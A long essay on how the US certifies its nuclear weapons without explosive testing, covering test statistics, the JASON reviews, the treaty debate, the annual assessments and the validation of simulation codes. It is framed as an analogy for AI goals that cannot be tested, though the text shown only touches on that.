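# Certifying US nuclear weapons without explosive testing, and what it shows about AI goals that cannot be tested

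## What nuclear tests showed about warheads before 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in September 1992. In such a test, a device undergoes a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The country has kept its warheads, and every year its weapons laboratories tell the president whether the warheads would work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia designs most of the rest. Since 1993 the laboratories have relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining and assessing the warheads without explosive tests.

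The laboratories therefore have to vouch for a device in conditions they are not allowed to create. Other fields, including artificial intelligence, have a similar problem. An AI system's goals may matter most in situations too dangerous to stage, such as when the system has a real chance to escape human control, and its developers then have to argue from other evidence. The nuclear laboratories have argued this way for decades, and part of the record is public.

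People were already arguing about whether US warheads would work in war before explosive testing stopped in 1992, and the tests alone could not settle the question.

### How a warhead works and what certification covered

A modern US warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, conventional high explosive compresses a plutonium core, or pit, until a chain reaction starts. Energy from the primary then sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the yield (the total energy released, stated as an equivalent weight of TNT). If the primary releases too little energy, the secondary may not ignite. Designers call a range of conditions like this, in which a small change turns success into failure, a "cliff". The margin is the distance between the expected operating point and the cliff.

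All of this happens in billionths of a second, at temperatures and pressures above those at the centre of the sun. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) states that no laboratory could generate such conditions. Engineers can test a warhead's firing circuits and other non-nuclear parts in large numbers, but they can test the nuclear package as a whole only by exploding it.

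Certification is the formal expert statement that a warhead type meets its requirements. In the testing era the Department of Defense ranked these requirements, with nuclear safety first, followed by size and weight, then safety against scattering plutonium, then reliability and yield. Where two requirements conflicted, designers had to favour the higher one. Ranking size and weight above reliability limited a warhead's margin. A heavier and bulkier warhead could have had more, but it would have needed a different missile or bomber to carry it. In 1982 the department added endurance and ease of rebuilding, but it left them unranked and described them as desirable goals.

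A certificate also came with conditions that had to be met after it was signed. The explicit ones required the armed services to replace short-lived components on schedule and keep the weapon within stated limits of temperature and exposure. Others, as Miller and colleagues pointed out, usually went unwritten. For example, the laboratories assumed that somebody would keep looking for faults in the stockpile and would have the means to resolve them.

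### One-point safety

The requirement at the top of the list went well beyond what tests could demonstrate. A warhead is one-point safe if the probability of a nuclear detonation is below one in a million when its high explosive goes off at a single spot, as may happen in a crash or a fire. The figure does not include the probability of the accident itself. Carl Walske, the assistant to the secretary of defense for atomic energy, set the standard in 1968, as Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (2014). Walske also set two limits on the probability of premature detonation through faulty components: one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. The U.S. Department of Defense still listed both limits in its 2020 handbook.

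Accident records could not show that the probability of a nuclear detonation in an accident was as low as one in a million. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence from a clean record alone would require about three million accidents without a nuclear detonation. The United States had had a few dozen accidents, and in many of the early ones the nuclear core was not in the weapon. Safety engineers at Sandia concluded in the late 1960s that far too few weapons had been exposed to accidents for meaningful statistics.

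The clean record also included narrow escapes. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs. A single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation, so a count of outcomes alone would include the accident as a success.

The Sandia engineers instead studied how parts behave in fires and crashes, and found that several of their own assumptions were false. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts could force switches closed. The engineers redesigned the electrical system around passive barriers and switches that stay safe when an accident destroys them. Weaver claims that such features support figures like one in a million with no explosive tests and only limited tests of other kinds. These figures rest on an argument about how the parts can fail, so their reliability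 depends on how completely the engineers identified the possible failures.

Those barriers keep stray energy away from the explosive. One-point safety concerns what happens if the explosive goes off anyway, and the laboratories did use explosive tests to check it. By 1958, according to Miller and colleagues, more than a third of all tests of a new kind of primary had been safety tests. Analysis then showed that these tests had missed the worst case. The laboratories drastically slowed production of one bomb, and the Air Force in effect grounded it.

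### What a handful of tests could establish

George Miller, a former director of Livermore who had earlier been responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests, argues against a return to explosive testing in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025). He writes that weapons "were never certified by nuclear tests". In his view, tests mattered but were often not the most important part of the certification process.

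Part of the reason is that a typical warhead type got fewer than ten tests in its whole life, including development. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) counts 1,054 tests, including 28 joint tests with the United Kingdom. But that total covers 47 years and many purposes, among them studying the effects of explosions on military equipment, the detection of foreign tests and civil engineering.

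Suppose that a type had five tests and all five succeeded. If each warhead fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of five successes in a row is (1 − p)^5. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

Five successful tests are therefore compatible with a warhead that fails up to 45% of the time. Ten successful tests lower that limit to about 26%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 tests of one warhead type without a failure, which is more than a quarter of all the tests the United States ever conducted.

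The test record alone could not rule out a failure rate of 45%. Nobody believed that so many warheads would fail, and the figure shows how much of that confidence had to come from what else designers knew: the physics, the results from similar designs, and the trials of separate parts. In *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, an introduction for new staff at Livermore, Raboin (2013) explained that there is too little test data to report a measured reliability for the nuclear package, and that there was too little even before testing stopped. When the laboratories report the reliability of a complete weapon to the Department of Defense, they simply assert a value of 1.0 for the nuclear package.

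Even the 45% is an oversimplification, because the formula wrongly assumes that the five devices were random samples of the stockpiled weapon in the conditions of its use. Miller wrote that, with very few exceptions, no stockpiled weapon was ever tested in anything resembling its intended use. Designers made compromises, some of them extensive, and then used calculation and judgement to relate the device they had fired to the one in the stockpile. Treaties added further compromises. After 1963 every US test took place underground, and from March 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union kept to a limit of 150 kilotons, so a warhead with a larger yield could no longer be tested at full yield.

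A successful test also did not explain much about why the device had worked. Instruments could record little of what happened inside an exploding warhead, so designers could infer the yield and a few other overall features, but seldom the details. They filled in the rest with computer simulations, adjusting the free parameters until the output matched the test. Sometimes two tests within one family of designs needed different adjustments, so a match did not necessarily mean that the simulation had the physics right.

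In Miller's account, the signature on a certificate represented the confidence of experts who had weighed simulations, non-nuclear experiments, design margins and test data, and whose peers had looked for flaws in their work.

### The two per cent estimate

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, tried to measure how often experts' predictions about nuclear tests had been wrong. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) wrote that a member of Congress might fairly ask why anyone should believe the experts. NASA had once put the risk of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in a hundred thousand, and by 2005 it had lost two Shuttles. Eardley and colleagues argued that for nuclear weapons, the old tests offer an objective check, which is the fraction of tests that confounded their planners, either because the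 yield was not what they expected or because there was a yield when they expected none.

Their answer was about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%. They said they had not gone through the records and had based the 24 on informal discussion with people from the laboratories. They suggested that a historian with no ties to weapons design or to the agency that runs the laboratories should make a proper count and publish it.

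The total is also off, though this matters less. The official list has 1,054 tests, some of which involved several devices fired together, which may explain part of the difference. With 24 surprises in 1,054 tests, the rate is 2.3%. The 24 is the less reliable figure, because what counts as a surprise depends partly on the definition and the people who supplied the estimate belonged to the institutions being examined.

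It is also hard to know which weapons the rate applies to. Eardley and colleagues thought that 2% probably overstates the risk of human error in the modern stockpile, because the laboratories had tested and analysed those weapons more carefully than earlier ones, and had used some tests deliberately to explore areas of uncertainty, where surprises are more likely. But Miller and colleagues had described a bias in the other direction 18 years earlier. Designers usually predicted the first test of a new device well because they built generous margins into it. They had more trouble later, when they trimmed the design to fit its missile, added safety features or tested it at extreme temperatures. An average over all tests can therefore understate the risk for warheads in service, which are closer to these later designs.

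### The 1987 case for testing

The same George Miller, then in charge of defence systems at Livermore, was the lead author of that earlier report. Members of Congress had asked whether explosive tests were necessary to find and correct faults in the stockpile, and Miller and his co-authors answered that they were.

Their main evidence was that 15 of the 41 warhead designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed further explosive tests to identify or resolve a problem. The authors described this as one-third of designs and said that three-quarters of these problems were discovered only because testing was still going on. So roughly a quarter of all designs had a problem that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They stressed that in each case the experts had thought the weapon reliable and adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. This share is much higher than 2%, but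 the 2% was a share of tests rather than designs. Twenty-four surprises in a thousand tests could still affect a large share of 41 designs.

A warhead for an air-launched cruise missile was ready for deployment when Los Alamos fired a final proof test at the lowest temperature in its specification. The primary produced only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the secondary. Earlier explosive tests had succeeded, and neither computer models nor non-nuclear tests, including some at the same low temperature, had revealed a problem. The designers changed the warhead, and a second cold test succeeded, but by 1987 they still could not reproduce the failure in a simulation from basic physics.

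The United States had come closer to a trial of working without tests from 1958 to 1961, when it observed a moratorium on explosive testing. In that period, designers at Los Alamos had to replace a dangerous material in one warhead, and they relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments to show that the new version would work. They were so confident in it that they did not test it as soon as the moratorium ended. The warhead entered service in April 1962. When they finally fired one, it gave only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be of military use.

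However, the list is less uniform than the headline suggests. The cruise missile warhead failed before deployment, so it was hardly a fault in a weapon already in service. Another entry is a warhead that Livermore knowingly deployed with a simpler design than required and later upgraded. Seven of the 15 designs shared a single ageing problem, which the laboratories had solved long before 1987. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without explosive tests, but credited this to judgement the designers had gained through testing.

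Ray Kidder, also of Livermore, studied the same history for the same members of Congress and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder (1987) reviewed 14 problem designs that opponents of a test ban often cited. He found that they had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile at the time, and that high confidence in its reliability was justified. This seems right for the old ageing problem. It is harder to accept for a 1980s warhead that gave less than its expected yield after a year in service. None of the known changes between the development and production versions could account for the shortfall.

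Miller's 1987 and 2025 papers hardly contradict each other on the facts. The 1987 report already said that there is no such thing as a thoroughly tested nuclear weapon, and that assessments depend primarily on scientific judgement. It also documented how a single failure can overturn a confident prediction, which is compatible with the later paper's point that a handful of successes cannot establish a low failure rate. Miller did change his mind about what keeps judgement sound. In 1987 he and his co-authors called tests the "final arbiters" of a designer's choices and doubted that computers would ever replace them. By 2025 he thought that better experiments and simulations had taken over most of that role. Both papers favoured the programme that Livermore was running at the time, which is a reason to look more closely at the evidence in each than at its conclusion.

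The 1987 report also forecast that, without explosive tests, experienced staff would handle stockpile problems about as well as before, but only until their judgement began to atrophy. Based on experience during the moratorium, the report said this decline might begin in as little as three to five years.

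## The end of testing and the search for a substitute, 1992 to 1999

The last US explosive test took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992 (some documents wrongly give the year as 1991). Nine days later, President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill containing the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, which suspended testing for nine months. After that, the amendment allowed a limited number of tests for limited purposes until 30 September 1996. It banned all later tests unless another country carried one out after that date.

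President Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and never conducted any of the tests that the amendment allowed. According to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, a chapter of a 2002 study of the test ban treaty, Clinton extended the moratorium first to September 1994 and then until the treaty negotiations ended in September 1996. He did so mainly to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and the armed services made this easier because they had no requirement for new designs that would need testing.

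The prohibition is still on the statute book, but it no longer applies, because India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so later. The US moratorium has been voluntary since 1998, and successive presidents have kept to it (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025).

Congress and Clinton set up stockpile stewardship in 1993. Its original aim was to preserve the country's core skills in nuclear weapons without testing, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The current mandate, in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, also requires the secretary of energy to ensure that the stockpile is safe, secure and reliable without underground tests. Clinton directed that the country stay able to resume testing within two to three years.

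The job of designing the programme went to Victor Reis, an engineer who had earlier run DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Reis became assistant secretary of energy for defense programs in August 1993 and stayed until 1999 (Spivey 2020, *The architect of stockpile stewardship*).

### Testing, rebuilding or science

The three proposals for keeping the warheads reliable were to resume testing, to rebuild the old warheads exactly as before, and to replace the tests with a scientific programme.

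The case for testing came from how the laboratories had worked until 1992. Tests had trained designers and shown whose judgement to trust. In *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), George Miller of Livermore recalled that the laboratories had promoted designers, himself included, for their ability to conduct successful tests. A scientist at Los Alamos compared the new situation to walking an obstacle course in the dark, where the last light had been a flash of lightning in 1992. A full test could expose an error that nobody was looking for, while a smaller experiment mostly tests what its planners thought to check.

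Explosive tests had done little to check warheads already in service. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories tested one stockpiled weapon type a year, but the National Academies found that all but two of these devices were newly produced. Even when they were free to test, the laboratories never saw a need to explode older warheads at regular intervals. They took samples apart and inspected them instead. The moratorium therefore took away little direct evidence about ageing, but it mattered much more to anyone who wanted to change a design or replace a part.

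Rebuilding seemed to offer a way to avoid such changes. If a warhead has worked in a test, an identical copy should work too, even without a better theory of why. The laboratories could keep replacing warheads indefinitely, each before it grew too old. Congress had already told the Department of Energy to prepare for a possible test ban before the moratorium, in a 1988 provision that is still in the U.S. Code. The department was to do this partly by keeping the materials, components, processes and people needed to remanufacture existing weapons.

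But by the 1990s the country had lost much of the industry that made the originals. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that only one of seven major production plants was still working near its Cold War pace, and that plant was taking warheads apart. Los Alamos was only starting to restore a limited ability to make pits. New production would also use modern processes, and weapon scientists knew that defects had often appeared in the move from the laboratory to the assembly line. The written records didn't contain everything the old workforce had known. When Los Alamos videotaped interviews with its older designers and engineers, an archivist was surprised by how many details had existed almost as folklore, passed from one generation to the next.

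There was also no single original to copy, because warheads of the same type had always differed slightly from one another. Remade parts would differ too. The National Academies expected the effects of these differences to be small, because US designs are not very sensitive to small variations, but conceded that nobody could calculate them reliably. Calling a rebuilt warhead a copy therefore means judging that the remaining differences do not matter. Los Alamos had got such a judgement wrong when it replaced one material in a warhead during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

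Reis wanted to base this kind of judgement more firmly on physics. Under his programme, scientists would divide the explosion into stages, study each stage in experiments, and combine the results in computer codes, which required a huge investment in computing. They would check the codes against the records of old tests, and take sample warheads apart every year to look for faults. Rebuilding remained part of the plan, since some parts would need replacing anyway.

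The old tests were poorly suited to this because, as GAO pointed out, the laboratories had designed only a few of them to collect data on uncertainties about a particular part of the nuclear package. The programme also needed another way to tell good designers from bad ones. C. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, said the question was "whether we can keep from fooling ourselves about how good we are". He thought the laboratories could, but only with the new experimental facilities. He had an interest in saying so, since Livermore was building one of the most expensive.

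### The 1995 JASON study

JASON, the scientific advisory group that later estimated how often tests had surprised their planners, studied the dispute in 1995. Fourteen scientists and engineers, including former weapon designers, considered whether the country could stay confident in its stockpile under a permanent test ban and whether small explosive tests would help.

*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) concluded that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. It based this on 50 years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. It assumed that the country would not develop new designs, so its conclusion does not cover a warhead that differs substantially from those already tested.

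They measured a warhead's margin as the gap between the lowest yield expected from its primary and the lowest yield needed to set off the secondary. The margins varied from type to type, but they judged all of them adequate and found simple ways to increase them. One involved the boost gas, a form of hydrogen that undergoes fusion inside the primary and greatly raises its yield. Part of the gas is tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years. The services can increase the margin by replacing the gas more often, or the laboratories can do so by adjusting the amount. Because a larger margin can absorb a larger error, this raises confidence without any improvement in theory.

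Drell and colleagues also reviewed past faults that had needed explosive tests to resolve, the kind of evidence that Miller and colleagues had used in 1987 to argue for continued testing. They attributed the faults mainly to incomplete or inadequate design work, which had happened partly because designers knew less and had weaker computers. They were persuaded that the laboratories had corrected the faults. The National Academies later added that the faults had all occurred within three years of a weapon entering the stockpile, and the current weapons were far older than that.

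This is reassuring about old warheads that nobody alters, but less so about rebuilt ones, because a remade part is new and may have new production faults. Drell and colleagues shared this worry. They wrote that, over the longer term, an accumulation of replacement parts made by changed processes might leave some margins too small. They therefore urged the laboratories to resist modifications, even those intended as improvements.

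### Why very small tests were poor value

Some officials and scientists hoped that a treaty would still allow very low-yield tests. Drell and colleagues reviewed the options and found that the tests easiest to fit into a ban would reveal the least.

| Yield of the test | What it could show | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT ("hydronuclear") | At best, that a primary is one-point safe | No present or expected need |
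| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | Partial, and possibly misleading |
| Up to 500 tons | The start of boosting | Useful only if tests continue indefinitely |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Full primary yield and ignition of the secondary | Possibly necessary if a serious fault appears |

To keep the yield of a hydronuclear test under 4 pounds, engineers have to alter the device so drastically that its implosion no longer resembles the real weapon's. Drell and colleagues had heard no persuasive case that such a test could detect a small change in a warhead's margin.

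It could at best confirm one-point safety, since the standard for that also sets a threshold of 4 pounds of yield. But the laboratories had already established the one-point safety of existing designs through calculation and larger tests. They could study any new accident scenario with computer models checked against the old data.

A limit of 500 tons was harder to dismiss. Boosting is a critical step, and there was evidence that designers could extrapolate from its first moments to the full yield of an identical primary. But a few years of such tests before a ban would improve the theory without checking parts made decades later. Checking those would require testing the rebuilt weapons, so the treaty could never become a complete ban. Drell and colleagues accepted that continuing tests could add to confidence, but they gave testing a lower priority than stewardship and larger margins. They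 thought the government should weigh the tests against their cost and their effect on other countries.

### The zero-yield treaty and its rejection

Eight days after the date on the JASON summary, 3 August 1995, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. The study had weakened the technical case for exempting very small explosions. An exemption would also have created problems. For example, to police a very low limit, countries would have had to let foreign inspectors make measurements at their test sites.

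The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the United States signed it. The United States interprets the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, which means subcritical experiments are allowed.

Clinton attached conditions to US support for the treaty. Under one of them, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of energy and defense informed the president that a test was critical to confidence in a weapon's safety or reliability. Drell and colleagues had also supported a permanent ban, provided that the country would be ready to leave it if a serious fault appeared.

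Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Approval required a two-thirds majority. Six former secretaries of defense had opposed the treaty.

James Schlesinger, who had led both the defense and energy departments, was an influential opponent. He argued that confidence in the stockpile was already declining as the weapons aged. Stewardship would not be complete until about 2010, and even then, he said, it might only begin to stop the decline. In 1999 nobody had results to refute him, because the main facilities were unfinished. But his argument also assumed that confidence would fall faster than the programme could restore it, and by his own account the loss so far had been slow.

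Reis blamed the defeat on politics. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Senate never debated the treaty and its safeguards as a single package, and he thought that was why the treaty lost. The vote did not lead to new tests. A senior Republican aide said at the time that almost no one wanted to argue for a return to testing. The treaty has still not entered into force. By December 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, but the United States and several others whose ratification it requires had not.

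### The annual assessment

Pentagon officials had worried from the start that if the laboratories found a serious fault, the government would lack the political will to test. Reis called this the "nub of the issue". When Clinton announced his support for a zero-yield treaty in 1995, he responded to this concern by requiring a yearly report on every warhead type, in which senior officials would have to say whether a test was needed.

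Clinton called this a certification, but the laboratories now call it an assessment. A warhead type stays certified until it is retired or the laboratories withdraw its certificate. Each year, the laboratories assess whether it still meets the standards it met when it was first certified. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes the process in the most detail, using the 2005 and 2006 cycles, each of which took about 14 months.

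First, for each warhead type, design teams at the laboratory that designed the nuclear package, or has since taken over responsibility for it, write a technical report with Sandia. They use results from warheads chosen at random from the stockpile, which staff take apart, inspect and test. If staff find a problem that might matter, they investigate its cause and extent. The report also covers the expected yield, its uncertainty, and any backlog of inspections. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, tells the teams not to use the report to lobby for new facilities or upgrades.

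Reviewers from the other laboratories then comment on the drafts, usually three to five of them. Los Alamos and Livermore are rivals as well as colleagues, so each has the skill and some incentive to find mistakes in the other's work. In 2006 the two laboratories also began to brief both directors together. The law now also lets the agency set up "dual validation teams" from the rival laboratory. These teams must have access to all the test data and do their own calculations and experiments.

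Each director also has a red team, which challenges the assessment and must include experts from both of the other laboratories. Members can interview staff without telling management in advance, and some are retired, which helps their independence. But GAO found that the red teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data. They could ask whether the design team had interpreted its evidence correctly, but had little means of finding evidence it had missed. The dual validation teams would fill that gap, but the agency does not have to create them, whereas the red teams are compulsory.

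The three laboratory directors then write their own reports, often called letters. Each director decides how to organise the report and is personally responsible for its conclusions. Besides assessing the warheads, the directors must summarise the red team's findings, state whether their scientific tools are adequate, and identify anything that makes an accurate judgement harder. Laboratory officials told GAO that the directors did not always agree about the tools.

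The commander of Strategic Command, which plans the use of nuclear weapons, sends separate advice. The commander relies mainly on a panel of experts, which meets for about a week every June to question the laboratories, the armed services and others. The panel says whether it thinks each type of weapon needs a test and where it disagrees with the laboratories. The commander reports whether confidence in each type has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and which other weapons could do the job if one type proved deficient. This gives the president a second opinion from the weapons' user, but it is only partly independent, because the panel depends on briefings from the laboratories and many of its members used to work for them or for the services.

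### The law and the question about testing

Congress made the assessment a legal requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2003. In December 2025 it moved the provision from section 2525 of title 50 of the federal code to section 6117 of title 10, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, so many documents still cite the old number. The directors and the commander must report by 1 December. The secretaries of defense and energy must pass the reports to the president by 1 February, unchanged but with their own conclusions, and the president must forward them to Congress by 15 March. If the president does not, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees by 30 March.

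A director or commander who thinks a nuclear test is necessary has to specify which test and explain why no other option would resolve the problem. Each report must also list tests that are not necessary but might have value, and assess whether the country is ready to carry them out. This second requirement makes it easier to express a doubt without calling for testing to resume.

A laboratory would not wait for the annual report to raise a fault that seemed to require an urgent test. Its head must report, as soon as practicable, any problem that significantly affects confidence in a weapon, and the agency then has ten days to inform the president, the two secretaries and the congressional defence committees. The U.S. Code also forbids anyone, including a representative of the president, to punish or restrain a director for presenting a professional view. This protection cannot remove subtler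 pressures, and critics have continued to call the assessment political. Outsiders have trouble judging whether the critics are right, because the law requires the reports to be classified.

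## Simulation codes, from fitting old tests to predicting, 1995 to 2026

Every year, each laboratory director has to say whether the laboratory's scientific tools are good enough to judge its warheads. The most important of these tools are the computer codes that simulate a nuclear explosion. In the testing era, designers adjusted the codes to match test results. Since the mid-1990s, the laboratories have tried to make the codes predict a warhead's behaviour without these adjustments, because there are no new tests to correct the codes.

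### What a weapons code computes

In Gibson's *One byte at a time* (2025), Jimmy Fung, who directs the integrated physics codes at Los Alamos, explains simulation using a mug of coffee. Forces act on the mug, heat flows through it and its materials respond. The equations for these processes treat space and time as continuous, but a computer has to work with separate pieces, so the code divides the object into small cells and time into short steps. At each step, it calculates the new state of every cell from the previous state of that cell and its surroundings.

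According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a warhead code has to simulate the detonation of the high explosive, the compression of the plutonium, the supersonic flow of material, and the movement of neutrons and X-rays. Tracking the neutrons and X-rays takes most of the computing time. Neutrons in a single grid cell travel in many directions and at many energies, so the code has to track them in three dimensions of space, two of direction and one of energy, as well as over time.

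Each stage of the explosion sets off a more energetic one. Kilogram for kilogram, plutonium fission releases about 20 million times as much energy as TNT. A small error in simulating the high explosive can therefore become a large error in the yield.

### Why the old codes needed adjusting

Computers in the testing era were too slow to simulate a full weapon in three dimensions, so designers assumed that the device was symmetrical and simulated it in one or two. Where they did not understand a process well enough, or computing it would have taken too long, they used an approximate formula with a free parameter, which they called a "knob". They calibrated the simulation by adjusting the knobs until it reproduced the results of a test.

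A calibrated model can match every measurement and still be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how fast a litre of water heats in a pan. The hob delivers 1,000 watts, but 300 watts escape into the room (for simplicity, this loss is constant). The engineer knows neither figure, ignores the loss and adjusts the hob's power in the model to fit the temperature readings. The water starts at 20°C and warms by 10°C a minute for seven minutes. With the power set to 700 watts, the model reproduces every reading.

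But after ten minutes the model predicts 120°C, while the water has stopped at 100°C because it is boiling. No reading below 100°C could have shown the engineer that boiling was missing from the model. The model also fails if someone insulates the pan so well that no heat escapes. The water then warms by about 14°C a minute, but the model still predicts 10°C a minute. The engineer had misjudged both the hob's power and the heat loss, and the two errors cancelled out only in the original pan.

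A wider pan that loses 400 watts would need the knob set to 600 watts, even though the hob has not changed. When one quantity needs different values in different trials, the knob is probably accounting for some other effect. Designers had the same warning sign when two tests in one family of warheads needed different calibrations.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Advanced Simulation & Computing Roadmap* (2006) acknowledges that calibration can hide errors that offset one another. It accepts calibrated codes as credible for conditions between or slightly outside those of past tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (1997) had likewise said the old approach worked extremely well as long as scientists did not stray too far from direct evidence.

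However, ageing and replacement parts slowly make the warheads less like the ones that were tested. In a strategy published by NNSA (2004), Everet Beckner, who ran the agency's defence programmes, called extrapolation with the old codes "certainly perilous". Calibration also makes the size of the error hard to estimate, because once scientists have adjusted a simulation to match a test, the closeness of the match doesn't measure how accurate the code will be elsewhere.

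### Verification and validation

The first remedy was to check the codes more systematically. NNSA distinguishes between verification, which checks whether the code solves its mathematical model accurately, and validation, which checks how accurately that model represents the real phenomenon. In the pan example, verification would confirm that 700 watts heats a litre of water by 10°C a minute, but only validation could reveal that the hob delivers 1,000 watts.

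Verification is harder for a weapons code, partly because dividing space into cells introduces errors. In 2013 laboratory staff showed a National Academies committee how one code's simulation of an implosion responded to changes in the parameters, in numerical choices such as cell size, and in the physical model. All three affected the result, but the parameters had the least effect. This was a problem for the laboratories' uncertainty estimates, which had concentrated on varying the parameters.

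The committee later heard that switching to a more modern model of a material's behaviour under pressure had made the results less accurate. This can happen in a calibrated code even when the new model is better, because the old one may have been cancelling an error elsewhere in the code. In this case, staff re-examined the material model in light of very recent results, and the committee thought an improvement to the code was very likely.

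The committee was more critical of how Los Alamos and Livermore documented their codes. A typical Livermore code had up to a million lines, plus about three million in shared libraries. Yet neither laboratory had systematic records of the physics, the algorithms or the software design. Both relied on the developers' memories, much as they had once relied on older designers for details of the warheads.

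To validate a code, the laboratories need experiments that they have not already used to set its knobs. The engineer with the pan could measure the hob's power separately, find that it was 1,000 watts, and start looking for the missing 300. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, told Gibson that scientists test their models at facilities such as the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, and then combine the models in large simulations to work out their consequences. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), codes for the laser's fusion experiments can also calculate what the instruments should record, so scientists can compare the prediction directly with the measurement.

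This reasoning can fail if a model does not hold in the conditions of a real explosion, or if the models do not interact as the programmers expected. A model can also be right about one quantity and wrong about another. The National Academies give the example of a simple theory of detonation in gases, which is often accurate to within 1 or 2%. Later experiments showed that its figures for some other quantities, such as pressure, were wrong by 10 to 15%. The Department of Energy's *Predictive Simulation*, which deals with civilian reactors, therefore asks scientists to identify the conditions in which a model stops being accurate as well as those in which it works.

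Sandia faced a smaller version of the problem after November 2006, when it lost the reactor that had supplied much of its data on how radiation affects electronic parts. Its engineers collected the old reactor's results and used them with data from other facilities to validate their simulations, work that the National Academies committee called outstanding. But Sandia could still run new radiation experiments elsewhere, whereas nobody can run a new experiment on a complete nuclear explosion.

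Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, worked out how many real experiments a statistical guarantee would take. They write a system's real performance, F, as the model's prediction, M, plus the model's error:

F = M + (F − M).

Simulations are enough to study M, but studying the error requires experiments on the real system. The number of experiments needed depends on how much each term can vary as the inputs change. In one version of Scovel and Steinwart's test, if the error varies a tenth as much as the prediction, 100 experiments are enough alongside 1,000 simulations. A good model therefore greatly reduces the number of experiments, but some are still necessary. For complete warheads, the laboratories have only the old tests, which mostly involved newly made devices. Scovel and Steinwart also consider systems that will operate in different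 conditions from those of the experiments. Any guarantee for such a system has to assume something about how the model's error changes between the two sets of conditions.

### Replacing the knobs

In 2006 NNSA planned to replace four knobs with models based on physics, one each in 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018. *Computational Weapons Science and Simulation*, NNSA's one-page summary of the targets, gives 2016 for the last one. NNSA numbered the knobs but did not say publicly what they stood for. For each knob, scientists would identify the physical process behind it, study that process in experiments and detailed simulations, and write a new model with parameters taken from theory or measurement. The laboratories could then use the old tests to confirm the code's predictions rather than to calibrate the code.

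NNSA expected the calibrated codes to become less certain as the warheads changed, and the physics-based codes to become more certain as research progressed. It called the point at which the physics-based codes became more certain than the calibrated ones the "point of sustainability". Dimitri Kusnezov, who ran the computing programme, argued that the country had to reach it to keep the testing moratorium. Part of the concern was that new designers could no longer learn by correcting their calculations against a test.

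By 2013 the first two dates in the schedule had passed, but the code developers told the National Academies committee that they still could not reliably predict several key phenomena without calibrating the code to the particular problem. They gave boosting and "energy flows" as examples.

### The energy balance problem

The best-known success of this approach concerned the energy balance problem. In the 1960s Livermore developed the first codes that could simulate the flow of material and radiation in two dimensions. When designers applied these codes to nuclear tests, some energy seemed to be missing, which would violate the conservation of energy. The discrepancy persisted for decades, according to Livermore accounts that Miller quotes.

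The law was not in doubt, so either the simulations were wrong or designers were misinterpreting the measurements. Designers could tolerate this while testing continued, and Livermore developed warheads for some 30 years with codes that could not account for all the energy. A code can therefore be useful for a long time while missing something important. The problem became more pressing after 1992, because designers could no longer rely on new tests to validate their codes.

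In December 2009 the Department of Energy gave one of its highest awards to Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist, for leading a team that had resolved a long-standing anomaly. The anomaly was almost certainly the "energy balance" problem, though Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009) does not use that name. Miller, then the director of Livermore, said that he had worked on it nearly 30 years earlier, and that the search for a physics-based model had failed for years because the physics was too complicated.

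The solution took about a decade. The team first identified the key physical processes, which came from two very different areas of physics. They then built computational tools to predict the effects, and finally ran experiments to check the theory. Hurricane compared this to understanding gravity. Realising that gravity keeps the planets in their orbits is a step forward, but scientists also have to calculate the orbits and compare them with observations.

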